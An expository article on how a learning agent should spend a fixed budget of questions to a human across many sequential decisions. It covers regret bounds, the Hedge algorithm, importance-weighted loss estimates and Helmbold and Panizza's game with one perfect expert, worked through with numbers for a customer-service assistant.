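# Querying a human under a fixed budget of questions

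## What it means to have a fixed budget of questions

Querying a human under a budget is a problem in machine learning in which an agent makes a long series of decisions and may ask for the right answer on only some of them. The agent may be a text classifier, a medical diagnosis system or an assistant built on a language model. The human knows the right answer, or at least a better one, but has limited time, so the agent needs a rule for choosing when to ask. Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, gave an early formal version of the problem, with tasks in mind such as sorting documents by relevance, where a program can gather the documents automatically but a person with some expertise has to classify them.

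The same shortage also arises when people supervise automated systems. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, describe a platform that must decide whether to flag each new post as harmful but can send only some posts to human reviewers. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give two examples. OpenTable's customer-service agents escalate cases under rules whose thresholds can be adjusted when staffing is tight, and Anthropic employees developed tools to triage competing requests from their AI agents.

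Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 customer requests in a row. For each request, it can follow any of 10 policies, such as "refund anything under $50" or "refund only with a receipt". Over the whole run, it may ask its supervisor up to 500 questions, an average of one for every 20 requests.

### The protocol

Three numbers fix the size of the problem. T is the number of rounds, one round being one decision. B is the question budget. N is the number of experts, meaning the predictors or policies that the agent can follow. The assistant has T = 10,000, B = 500 and N = 10. (Many authors write n for the number of rounds, and m, L or k for the budget.) Each round then goes as follows:

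1. A situation arrives. Its correct answer, called the label, already exists but stays hidden.
2. Each of the N experts recommends an action.
3. The agent acts, usually by following one expert or by taking a weighted vote.
4. If the agent has asked fewer than B questions so far, it may ask one more, and the human reveals the label.
5. The agent suffers a loss if it acted wrongly, whether or not it ever finds out. If it saw the label, it also updates its view of which experts to trust.

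*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the standard textbook, and *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) use essentially this protocol. An "expert" here need not be a person or predict well, and the refund rule above is an expert in this sense. Research on deferral, where a model hands hard cases to people, often uses the word for the human reviewer instead.

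An assistant must keep handling requests after it runs out of questions. If it asks its 500th and last question at request 3,000 of 10,000, it must handle the remaining 7,000 with what it has learned by then. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the better-known problem of "bandits with knapsacks", in which every action yields feedback and play stops as soon as the budget runs out.

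### Regret, adversaries and thresholds

Regret is the usual measure of success. It is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark, most often the single expert that turns out to have been best:

Regret = (agent's total loss) − (smallest total loss among the N experts)

If the assistant makes 1,400 errors and the best of its 10 policies would have made 1,000, its regret is 400. Low regret does not guarantee good decisions, because if every policy is poor, the assistant can match the best of them and still do badly.

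The modest benchmark makes small budgets workable because the agent only has to find a good expert, not learn the whole task from scratch. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (2025) uses the expert framework for this reason, to cope with extremely small label budgets. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that a simple forecaster has expected regret of at most T√(2 ln N / B). For the assistant, this bound is about 960 more errors than the best policy makes. If the assistant could ask a question on every request, the bound would be about 215.

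Other papers measure regret against other benchmarks, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with an ideal one that is given the model's reliability at each level of confidence. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares the agent with the human mentor it consults.

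A regret bound holds only for certain kinds of sequence. In a stochastic sequence, inputs and outcomes are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, as when every request comes from the same mix of refunds and delivery complaints. An adversarial sequence is as bad for the agent as possible. For example, one of the 10 policies might be right on the first 5,000 requests, long enough for the assistant to rely on it, and wrong on the next 5,000. This can happen without anyone intending it, so a guarantee against adversarial sequences covers customers who change their habits as well as customers who cheat.

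In the worst case, an agent needs a number of labels proportional to T to keep regret on the order of √T. But Castro and colleagues show that on the order of √T labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors, when one expert's expected loss stays below that of every other expert by a constant margin.

A confidence interval is the range in which an estimated quantity probably lies. If the supervisor's answers show that a policy was right on 80 out of 100 requests, a 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. With 400 answers and the same success rate, it runs from 76% to 84%.

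The asking threshold is the level of uncertainty, or of expected benefit, above which the agent asks. If the assistant asks whenever the interval is more than 10 percentage points wide, it asks in the first of these situations (16 points) but not in the other (8 points). With a threshold of 20 points, it would have stopped asking after about 60 answers. A threshold tightens when it rises, because fewer situations then qualify for a question, and loosens when it falls.

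### The two benefits of an answer

An answer can correct the current decision and inform later ones. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026) gives a medical example. When a diagnostic model refers a patient to a human expert, the expert's examination settles that patient's case and supplies a data point that can make the model more accurate and so less reliant on the expert. Helmbold and Panizza had earlier pointed out that a learner that does not ask has less information, so its later predictions can be expected to suffer.

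Correction is worth the same at any point in the run, and 500 questions can correct at most 500 decisions. The value of teaching depends on how many rounds are left. If one answer lowers the assistant's error rate from 20% to 15%, it prevents about 450 later errors when it comes at request 1,000, but only about 50 at request 9,000.

An agent that values questions only for correcting its current decision can get stuck guessing. Cui and colleagues study yes-or-no decisions in which a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a question carries a penalty of Δ. An untrained learner is wrong half the time, so if Δ is above 1/2 and the learner considers only the current round, it never asks. With Δ at 0.6, it would make about 5,000 errors in 10,000 requests, for a total penalty of about 5,000. If asking 500 questions at the start reduced its error rate to 20%, the total penalty would be about 2,200, with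 300 from the questions and about 1,900 from the remaining errors.

When labels come only from questions, an assistant can also stop asking too early. A policy that is right two times out of three has about a 30% chance of being right on all of its first three answered requests. An assistant that treats this perfect record as the policy's true accuracy stops asking, so it gets no more labels that could correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lower end of the confidence interval as the estimate of accuracy, so that having few labels is a reason to ask.

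An answer can correct the current decision and provide a label for training. Counting both benefits is harder than counting one because they are measured in different units. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) attributes the difficulty to defining a reward that balances the immediate cost of a query against the long-term value of the label for training. Rules for spending a budget differ largely in which benefit they count. Rules designed for teaching tend to use questions early, while rules designed for correction save them for decisions where an error would do the most harm.

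### Choices that change the problem

The answer to a question can come before or after the agent acts. In the protocol above it comes after, so it can improve only later decisions. Helmbold and Panizza handle the other case by keeping two counts. "Total error" is the number of wrong predictions, and "mistakes" excludes those on which the learner asked, since it could wait for the answer before acting. If an assistant guesses wrong 1,200 times and asked on 150 of those occasions, its total error is 1,200 but it made only 1,050 mistakes. The two counts differ by at most the number of questions.

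What the agent sees in rounds when it does not ask also matters. Russo and colleagues analyse both extremes. With full feedback, the agent learns after every round how each action would have done, so a question is useful only because the answer arrives before the agent acts. With feedback only in the queried rounds, the agent needs each question both to correct its current action and to learn for later rounds. Many real cases lie in between. For example, the assistant might hear from customers it wrongly refused but never from those it wrongly refunded. The general theory of incomplete feedback is called partial monitoring. Answers can also arrive late. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, each deferred case joins a queue, and its label appears only once a reviewer has reached it.

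The limit can take several forms. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) impose a hard cap on language-model agents, usually one to three questions per task. The agent may ask fewer, but once it reaches the cap, the system blocks further questions and the agent carries on without them. Even with a hard cap, someone has to decide what counts as a question. Zhang and colleagues exempt exchanges that the task's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity.

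A looser limit applies only on average. If the assistant flips a coin on each request and asks with probability 5%, it asks 500 questions on average but goes over 500 in nearly half of all runs. In the setting Efroni and colleagues study, this looser limit doesn't improve the order of the best achievable regret. Their lower bound holds even when the agent meets its budget only on average, and their algorithms match its order without ever exceeding the budget. Plaut and colleagues set no number and instead require that the share of rounds with a question approach zero as T grows.

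A designer can replace the limit with a penalty for each question, which the agent trades off against its losses. Wang and colleagues use separate penalties for interrupting the person and for the time the answer takes, so a question that the agent withdraws in time incurs only the interruption penalty. Penalties make the mathematics convenient, but they have to be in the same units as the losses. Efroni and colleagues object that this is often impossible, because there is no clear way to convert a user's annoyance at being asked into units of recommendation quality. A cap avoids that conversion, although choosing a cap of 500 rather than 600 requires a rough judgement of the same kind.

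Finally, the budget may be available at once or arrive over time. The assistant could have all 500 questions from the start, or receive 5 more with every 100 requests. Efroni and colleagues analyze how this timing affects regret when each answer reveals only how well the chosen action did. Steady release gives a guarantee of the same order as having all the questions at the start. If the whole budget is held back until the last 500 requests, the assistant must handle the first 9,500 without asking anything, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

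### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Suppose the assistant has 500 questions for 10,000 requests and has used 400 by request 5,000. It now has one question for every 50 remaining requests, down from one for every 20 at the start, which is a reason to raise the threshold for asking. But fewer requests remain with each round, and a question left over at the end has no value, which is a reason to lower it. Answers can also teach the assistant to make better decisions later, but a late answer has few decisions left to improve. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which of these effects is strongest.

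The threshold for asking is easy to confuse with the rate of asking. An agent with a constant threshold may ask less and less often because it has become more certain. Whether a threshold is constant also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the problem studied by Cui and colleagues, where each question carries a penalty, the short-sighted learner asks only about cases within a certain distance of its decision boundary. That distance shrinks over time, so the threshold seems to become stricter. Measured by error probability, however, the threshold is constant, because the learner asks whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds Δ.

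Methods for deciding when to ask differ in what they assume about the future. The worst-case form of label-efficient prediction uses no threshold and asks at random, with the same probability throughout. Other methods ask when the predictors disagree, so questions become rarer as one expert gains most of the weight. Efroni and colleagues show that when situations come from a fixed distribution, an agent does well by asking at every opportunity until the budget runs out. An agent that faces a few very high-stakes decisions has reason to ask only when the benefit exceeds the expected future benefit lost by having one question fewer. For settings where a single error can be irreversible, Plaut and colleagues drop the fixed cap and let the agent keep asking, at a rate that falls towards zero.

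## Asking at random moments, for protection against the worst case

The simplest way to use a budget of B questions over T rounds is to ask at random, with probability B/T in every round, whether the request looks easy or hard. For the assistant, that probability is 5%. The timing is random because anyone who can predict when the agent will ask can make its questions useless. The drawback is that many questions will go to requests that every policy handles correctly.

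### Why predictable questions fail

Suppose the assistant has two policies and asks about every 20th of 10,000 requests. An adversary who knows this makes both policies right on those 500 requests. On the other 9,500, the policies disagree and the same one is always right. The 500 answers don't reveal which one, so the assistant behaves the same way whichever policy is right. In at least one of these two cases, it makes 4,750 or more errors on average. The better policy makes none, so the regret is at least 4,750, and it grows in proportion to T.

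Asking about the first 500 requests has the same weakness. So does any deterministic rule that reacts to the requests, because an adversary who knows the rule can work out beforehand which requests will trigger a question. The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* concludes that a forecaster has to choose its questions at random to achieve anything nontrivial.

The assistant flips a weighted coin for each request, so every request has the same 5% chance of leading to a question. If a policy errs on 2,000 requests, about 100 of those errors will be among the roughly 500 requests the assistant checks, wherever the adversary places the errors. This holds even if the adversary sees which earlier requests led to questions, because the next flip doesn't depend on them.

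### Hedge

The agent also needs a way to use the answers to decide how much to trust each expert. Suppose first that it sees every outcome. If the assistant knew that one of its 10 policies was perfect, it could follow the majority of the remaining policies and discard each policy after its first error. Each time the majority was wrong, at least half of the remaining policies would be eliminated, so the assistant would make at most three mistakes.

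Usually no policy is perfect, and discarding policies after one error could eliminate the best one. An algorithm called Hedge, or the exponentially weighted average forecaster, lowers a policy's weight after an error instead. Every policy, or "expert", starts with weight 1. After each round, the agent multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate and the loss is 0 for a correct recommendation, 1 for an error, or a value in between. In the next round, the agent picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

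For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, a good learning rate is about 0.043. At that rate, each error reduces a policy's weight by about 4%, and a policy with 50 more errors than another has about 12% of the other's weight.

The random choice of policy is a second defence against an adversary. If the assistant always followed the policy with the most weight, the adversary could make that policy wrong every time. With two policies that always disagree, the assistant would make 10,000 errors and the better policy at most 5,000. When the predictions are numbers, the assistant can return their weighted average instead of picking one, as in the experiments of *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors*.

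Hedge has regret of at most √(T ln N / 2) on any sequence. For the assistant, this means at most about 107 more errors than the best policy makes.

### Dividing each loss by the chance of seeing it

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied what happens when the agent sees an outcome only if it asks, a model that Helmbold and Panizza had proposed in 1997. The textbook gives the algorithm in this form, with p = B/T as the chance of asking:

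1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert with probability proportional to its weight and follow it.
3. Flip a coin that comes up "ask" with probability p.
4. If it comes up "ask", get the label and work out the loss of every expert. Divide each loss by p, and multiply the expert's weight by e^(−η × loss / p).
5. Otherwise, leave the weights as they are.

One question is enough to score all 10 policies, because the assistant knows what each of them recommended.

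The division in step 4 corrects for the rounds that the agent doesn't see. With p at 5%, the agent sees an error with probability 5% and counts it as 20. Otherwise the error counts as 0, so the average is 1. This estimate is called an importance-weighted loss. It is correct on average but much noisier than the true loss.

### Where the bound comes from

The proof tracks W, the total weight of all experts, which starts at N. Let L be the total estimated loss of any one expert. Let A be the experts' average estimated loss in a round, weighted by the agent's chance of following each one, and let S be the sum of A over all rounds.

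At the end of the run, W is at least as large as the weight of any single expert:

W ≥ e^(−ηL)

There is also a limit on how large W can be. For x ≥ 0, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. An estimated loss never exceeds 1/p, so its square is at most 1/p times the estimated loss itself. In each round, W therefore changes by a factor of at most 1 − ηA + η²A/(2p). Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives:

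ln W ≤ ln N − ηS + η²S/(2p)

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives:

S − L ≤ ln N/η + ηS/(2p)

Averaged over the coin flips, S equals the agent's expected loss, which is at most T, and L equals the expert's true loss. With p = B/T, this gives the bound:

Expected regret ≤ ln N/η + ηT²/(2B)

The term ln N/η is the part of the bound due to learning slowly, and ηT²/(2B) is the part due to reacting to noisy estimates. The best learning rate, √(2B ln N)/T, makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of T√(2 ln N / B). For the assistant, the best learning rate is about 0.0048, each term is about 480, and the bound is about 960.

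| Questions | Chance of asking | Weight of one observed error | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 200 | 3,035 |
| 500 | 5% | 20 | 960 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 5 | 480 |
| Every outcome seen | – | 1 | 107 |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the bound. With four questions or fewer, the bound exceeds 10,000, so it guarantees nothing. The last row is half of what the formula gives for 10,000 questions because it uses Hedge's own analysis. That analysis has no importance-weighted losses, so the factor of 1/2 in the noise term becomes 1/8.

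The derivation also shows why the chance of asking should stay constant during the run. If it varied from round to round, the T²/B in the noise term would become the sum of 1/p over all rounds. For a given expected number of questions, that sum is smallest when p is constant. If the assistant asked with probability 8% in the first half and 2% in the second, it would still ask 500 questions on average, but its bound would rise from 960 to about 1,200. Each observed error in the second half would count as 50, which would add more noise than the higher rate removed in the first half.

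### Many experts, and infinitely many

The bound grows only with the square root of ln N, so the list of experts can be long. Suppose the assistant considers every policy of the form "refund anything under x", with x in whole cents up to $1,000. That makes 100,000 policies instead of 10, but the bound with 500 questions rises only from 960 to about 2,150.

Asking at random moments can fail to protect the agent when the list is infinite. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes a sequence in which the correct answer depends on whether a number lies above or below an unknown boundary between 0 and 1. The first case is 0.5, and each later case is the midpoint of the interval that still contains the boundary. Even an agent that has seen every earlier answer has a 50% chance of guessing the next one wrong. In every round it must either guess or ask, which also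 adds to its regret, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Randomizing the questions doesn't help, because the sequence doesn't depend on the agent's decisions. Rounding the boundary to whole cents solves the problem, because the interval shrinks to a single cent after about 17 halvings.

### What no rule can improve

*Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005), the journal version of the paper, gives a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to a constant factor. The textbook proves the case of two experts as follows.

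One expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. A hidden coin flip decides which is better. With a budget of B questions, the better expert is right in each round with probability 1/2 + 1/(4√B), which is about 51.1% for 500 questions. The sampling error in 500 answers is about 2.2 percentage points, twice the size of this advantage. Whatever the agent does, it has at least a 28% chance of following the wrong expert in each round, and each time it does, it adds 1/(2√B) to its expected regret. Over T rounds, the expected regret is therefore at least 0.14 T/√B, or about 63 errors for 10,000 rounds and 500 questions.

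For more experts, the lower bound also grows with √(ln N). A version in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) gives about 127 errors for the assistant with its 10 policies. The best worst-case guarantee for 500 questions is therefore between 127 and 960 errors.

No way of timing the questions, whether asking early, asking when uncertain or holding questions back, can improve on the order of T√(ln N / B) for all sequences. The proof uses outcomes drawn independently from one distribution rather than chosen maliciously, and every question is equally informative. The problem is hard because the experts are almost equally good. The limit assumes that answers arrive after the agent has acted. Russo and colleagues obtain faster rates when answers arrive before the agent acts.

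### Keeping a hard cap

Since coin flips meet the budget only on average, an agent with a hard cap has to ask slightly less often. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* shows that if the expected number of questions is g below the budget B, the chance of exceeding B is at most e^(−g²/(2B)). If the assistant aims for 404 questions instead of 500, its chance of exceeding 500 is at most 1 in 10,000.

To rule out the remaining cases, the agent can stop asking once it has spent the budget. Russo and colleagues combine this hard cap with a lower asking probability. Even if every decision went wrong in the runs where the cap takes effect, those runs would add at most 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 error to the expected regret. For the assistant, the hard cap raises the bound from 960 to about 1,070.

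Another method uses exactly 500 questions. The assistant divides the run into 500 blocks of 20 requests and asks about one randomly chosen request in each block. It follows one policy throughout a block and updates the weights at the end. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (Cheng, Zhou and Ji, 2023) uses this method for agents that are penalized each time they change their action, because it limits changes as well as questions. If changes carry no penalty, applying Hedge's bound to the 500 checked requests and multiplying by 20 gives a regret of at most 480, half the bound for coin flips.

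The drawback of asking one question per block is that the questions become partly predictable. Once the assistant has asked its question, it won't check the remaining requests in that block, and a customer who notices this can take advantage of it. Cheng and colleagues assume that the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, but the coin-flip bound also holds against an adversary who reacts to past questions and actions.

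### Slightly more than logarithmically many questions

Dividing the bound on regret by T gives a bound per round of √(2 ln N / B), which for a fixed N depends only on the number of questions, B. If the budget grows without limit as the run gets longer, however slowly, the expected regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Regret can still vary widely between runs when its expected value is low. Hannan consistency is a stronger property, which requires the average regret in a single endless run to go to zero with probability 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2004 that about (ln T)(ln ln T)² questions in the first T rounds are enough to achieve it. The later result in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* requires only that the number of questions grow faster than log T × log log T.

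The textbook's algorithm divides time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and starts over in each one. The number of questions per period grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the period's position in the series. T rounds contain only about log₂ T periods, so the total number of questions stays small. The chance of asking is constant within a period but falls from one period to the next, because each period is twice as long as the last but has barely more questions.

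This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to total regret. Total regret can keep growing while regret per round falls, as long as it grows more slowly than T. But regret per round falls very slowly. At 10,000 rounds, log₂ T × log₂ log₂ T is about 50, and with 50 questions the bound is 30 extra errors per 100 requests. At a billion rounds, the formula gives about 147 questions, and the bound is still about 18 extra errors per 100 requests, or 177 million in total. A designer who needs a useful guarantee over a realistic number of rounds should budget far more questions than this.

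The guarantees for individual runs are weaker still. For the assistant with 500 questions, the textbook gives a bound of about 8,300 errors that holds with 95% probability. This bound is also of order T/√B, but its constants are too large for it to be of practical use here.

### Kinder sequences

A guarantee against the worst case may sacrifice more than it gains if real requests don't come from an adversary. Mitra and Gopalan show how an agent can still ask at random and do better when losses are steady. They measure steadiness with Q, the sum over all rounds and experts of the squared distance between an expert's loss and that expert's average loss.

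The algorithm predicts each expert's next loss from a random sample of the losses it has seen, and divides only the difference between prediction and outcome by p. Suppose an expert's predicted loss is 0.30, its actual loss is 0.35, and p, the probability of asking, is 5%. The ordinary estimate is 0.35 × 20 = 7 if the assistant asks and 0 if it doesn't. The new estimate is 0.30 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.3 if it asks and 0.30 if it doesn't. Both estimates average 0.35, but the new one varies far less.

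With the best learning rate, the bound becomes √(2QT ln N / B). It equals the ordinary bound when Q = T and is lower when Q is smaller. If the losses of all 10 policies typically stay within about 0.1 of their averages, Q is about 1,000 and the assistant's bound falls from 960 to about 300. The benefit is much smaller when each loss is either 0 or 1. If each policy errs on a random 10% of requests, its loss has a variance of 0.09 per request, so Q is about 9,000 and the bound falls only to about 910.

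Mitra and Gopalan also prove a bound that depends only on Q*, the variation of the best expert's losses. In their example, both B and Q* are about √T, and regret falls from order T^(3/4) to order √T. But the proof requires a learning rate of at most 1/(162N), which is too small for short runs. For the assistant, the resulting bound is above 370,000 errors in a run of 10,000 decisions. When they wrote, it was not known whether an algorithm could achieve the Q* bound without such a restriction.

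When losses are steady, the same number of questions gives a better guarantee. The algorithm of Castro and colleagues instead saves questions when one expert is clearly better than the rest, while keeping the optimal worst-case regret. It does this by comparing the experts' predictions to decide when to ask, which isn't possible when the decision is a coin flip with a fixed probability.

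## How the chance of asking depends on rounds and questions left

An agent that asks with the same probability in every round ignores how many questions and rounds it has left. Helmbold and Panizza worked out how the probability should depend on both in a simplified version where one expert is always right. They treated this version as a game between the agent and an adversary, and found the lowest expected number of mistakes that any agent can guarantee.

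### A game with one perfect expert

In each of T rounds, N experts predict yes or no, and the adversary chooses both their predictions and the correct answers. At least one expert must be right in all T rounds. The agent knows this, but not which expert it is. The agent can ask at most B questions, and a wrong guess counts as a mistake only in a round where it doesn't ask.

The agent keeps a list of the experts that have agreed with every answer so far. If all the experts on the list agree, the agent already knows the right answer and doesn't need to ask. If they disagree, an answer removes at least one of them. With N experts, an agent with N − 1 questions can therefore ask at every disagreement and make no mistakes. If one of the assistant's 10 policies were perfect, 9 questions would be enough, and the other 491 of its 500 would be unnecessary.

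With fewer than N − 1 questions, the number of mistakes depends on the length of the run. The adversary can make one expert disagree with all the others and repeat these predictions every round until the agent asks. If the agent is sure to ask eventually, the adversary makes the majority right, so the answer removes only one expert. If the agent might never ask, the adversary makes the lone expert right, and the expected number of mistakes grows without limit as the run gets longer.

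### The recurrence

Three numbers describe the state of the game: n experts still on the list, t rounds left and q questions left. Let V(n, t, q) be the expected number of mistakes from that point on if both sides play as well as possible. Some cases are simple:

- V(1, t, q) = 0, because the agent has found the perfect expert.
- V(n, t, q) = 0 if t ≤ q, because the agent can ask in every remaining round.
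- V(n, t, 0) = t/2 if n is at least 2, because the adversary can keep the experts divided and the agent can do no better than flip a fair coin.

In any other state, suppose that i experts dissent from the remaining n − i, with i at most half of n. The agent follows the majority and asks with probability p. There are four possible outcomes, with these expected mistakes:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
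|---|---|---|
| Majority right | V(n − i, t − 1, q − 1) | V(n, t − 1, q) |
| Dissenters right | V(i, t − 1, q − 1) | 1 + V(n, t − 1, q) |

The adversary knows p, but not how the coin will land, and chooses the row with the higher average. Asking usually makes the top row worse, because the agent gives up a question and rules out only the dissenters. It makes the bottom row better, because the agent avoids a mistake and rules out the majority. Unless it is best to ask for certain, the agent should choose the p that makes the two averages equal:

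p = 1 / (1 + V(n − i, t − 1, q − 1) − V(i, t − 1, q − 1))

On an even split, the two V terms are equal and p is 1, so the agent always asks. On an uneven split, p is smaller the more the agent would lose by using a question only to learn that the majority was right. V(n, t, q) is the result for the worst split for the agent.

### Three experts and one question

Suppose there are three experts, 100 rounds and one question, and one expert dissents in every round. If the question is asked with t rounds left, counting the current one, an answer in favour of the dissenter ends the game, while an answer in favour of the majority leaves two experts, no questions and (t − 1)/2 expected mistakes. The formula gives the chance of asking as p = 2/(t + 1), which is about 2% in the first round, 4% with 50 rounds left and 100% in the last round.

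With these probabilities, the agent asks after 33 rounds on average. If the dissenter is always right, the agent has made 33 mistakes by then. If the majority is always right, it has made none, but it then has to guess between two experts for the remaining 66 rounds and so also makes 33 mistakes on average. The recurrence gives the same result. If the majority is right in the first round, the average number of mistakes is 49.5 × 2/101 + 32.67 × 99/101 = 33, and if the dissenter is right, it is 33.67 × 99/101 = 33.

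Simpler ways of timing the question do worse. An agent that asks immediately can expect 49.5 mistakes if the majority is right, and one that asks in a round chosen uniformly at random from the 100 can expect 49.5 if the dissenter is right.

With the best timing, the agent usually asks early, even though p rises throughout. It has about a 75% chance of using its question in the first 50 rounds. The later, higher values of p apply only if the agent still has its question, and in most runs it has already used it.

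### When a later question is worth more

Helmbold and Panizza prove that the number of rounds enters the solution in a simple way:

V(n, t, q) = (t − q) × V(n, q + 1, q)

The agent only has to solve the case with one more round than questions, then multiply that case's value by the number of rounds minus the number of questions. With three experts and one question, that case has two rounds and a value of 1/3, so 100 rounds have a value of 99 × 1/3 = 33. A table of at most N × N values, calculated once, is enough to find every asking probability for a run of any length.

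The recurrence gives these expected mistakes:

| Questions | 3 experts, 100 rounds | 4 experts, 100 rounds | 10 experts, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 33 | 49.5 | 4,999.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 24.5 | 4,999 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3,332 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2,499 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1,874 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1,428 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1,249 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 999 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four experts, one question saves only half a mistake. The adversary splits the experts two against two, and the agent asks. Whatever the answer, two experts could still be the perfect one, and they can disagree in all 99 remaining rounds. With two questions, an even split would let the agent find the perfect expert, so the adversary does better by having one expert disagree with the other three. The second question saves 25 mistakes, and a third saves another 24.5.

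The same thing happens with longer lists. If N is at least 2^(B+1), the adversary can keep the list roughly evenly split until the questions run out, and the agent can expect (T − B)/2 mistakes. With 1,024 experts, each of the first nine questions prevents only half a mistake. By contrast, each additional question lowers the worst-case bound for asking at random by less than the one before. When one expert is perfect and the budget is close to N − 1, a few more questions can prevent more mistakes than all the earlier ones combined. For the assistant with 10 policies, the ninth question prevents 999 mistakes.

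### How the probability moves during a run

Suppose four experts and t rounds are left, and one expert dissents. With two questions left, an answer in favour of the majority would leave three experts, one question and (t − 2)/3 expected mistakes, so the chance of asking is p = 3/(t + 1). With one question left, the same answer would leave (t − 1)/2 expected mistakes, so p = 2/(t + 1). With three questions left, the agent has enough to ask at every disagreement.

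| Rounds left | 3 questions left | 2 questions left | 1 question left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 100% | 14% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 27% | 18% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The probability of asking rises with each round in which the agent doesn't ask a question and falls when it asks one. In an actual run, an answer also shortens the list of experts. If an agent with four experts and two questions learns that the majority was right, it has three experts and one question left. The probability that it asks about the next lone dissenter is again 2/(t + 1), so it drops by about a third and then starts rising again.

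The same pattern holds for longer lists when the agent has exactly one question too few to ask at every disagreement. Its probability of asking about a lone dissenter is then (q + 1)/(t + 1). The assistant with 10 policies, 8 questions and 10,000 requests left would have about a 0.09% chance of asking.

An answer can also raise the probability of asking. Suppose five experts are left, two of them dissent, and the agent has two questions. It asks with probability 3/(t + 1). If the answer shows that the dissenters are right, only those two experts remain. The agent is then certain to ask the next time they disagree, because its last question can show which of them is right.

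The agent randomizes mainly when deciding whether to ask. It predicts with the majority of the experts on its list, and chooses its prediction by coin flip only when they split evenly or it has run out of questions. Helmbold and Panizza prove that randomizing other predictions wouldn't lower the worst-case number of mistakes. Hedge, by contrast, has to randomize its predictions to guard against an adversary. Here, an adversary that makes the majority wrong takes a risk, because the agent might ask in that round and rule out most of the list. Once the agent has no questions left, that risk is gone, and an agent that kept following the majority could be wrong every time.

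### Bounds for long lists of experts

Helmbold and Panizza found no closed formula for V, but they give simple bounds. If an agent follows the majority and asks at most B questions on average, with B no more than N/3, an adversary can force at least 2T/(9B) expected mistakes.

The adversary selects 3B experts and divides the run into 3B equal blocks. In each block, a different one of these experts says yes and everyone else says no. The adversary picks one of the 3B at random to be the perfect expert. The agent follows the majority and says no, so it errs throughout the perfect expert's block unless it asks there. With B questions for 3B blocks, it has at most a 1/3 chance of asking in that block. Each block has T/(3B) rounds, so the expected number of mistakes is at least 2/3 × T/(3B).

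A simple random rule comes within a factor of order log N of this bound. The agent asks with probability B/T whenever the experts on its list disagree. Each time it asks and the majority is wrong, it removes at least half the list, which can happen at most log₂ N times. The agent makes at most T/B − 1 mistakes on average before each halving, so its expected total is at most (T − B) log₂ N / B.

For 1,500 experts, 10,000 rounds and 500 questions, the lower bound is about 4 mistakes, and the random rule guarantees at most 200. The agent can do better by asking more often when the experts are more evenly divided. If r is the share of experts who dissent and M is the number of mistakes the agent is willing to accept, it asks with this probability:

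p = log₂ N / (log₂ N + M log₂(1/r))

In the example, an agent that asks with probability 24% on an even split and 3% for a lone dissenter makes at most 33 mistakes and asks at most 500 questions, both on average.

These guarantees are much stronger than those without a perfect expert. For the same numbers, the general bound for asking at random allows about 1,710 more errors than the best expert makes. That excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, while the bounds here shrink in proportion to 1/B. *Prediction Learning and Games* links the two cases with a bound that approaches the faster rate as the best expert makes fewer errors.

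### What the solution leaves out

Few real problems have a perfect expert. Helmbold and Panizza point out that an agent can construct one if some expert makes only a few mistakes. The agent adds copies of each expert that reverse its predictions in particular rounds, so that one copy makes no mistakes. But allowing each of the assistant's 10 policies one error in 10,000 requests takes 100,010 experts, and guaranteeing no mistakes then takes 100,009 questions, about ten times the number of requests.

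The solution also covers only yes-or-no predictions and treats all mistakes as equally bad. When some decisions matter more than others, an agent can still calculate backwards from the last round, but it must also account for how much each decision matters.

Another limit is the assumption that an adversary chooses the situations. Helmbold and Panizza thought worst-case bounds were often too pessimistic and left open the case where situations arrive at random. Hanneke and Yang study this case in *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (2021), which covers how a learner can trade mistakes against questions when its data come from a fixed distribution.

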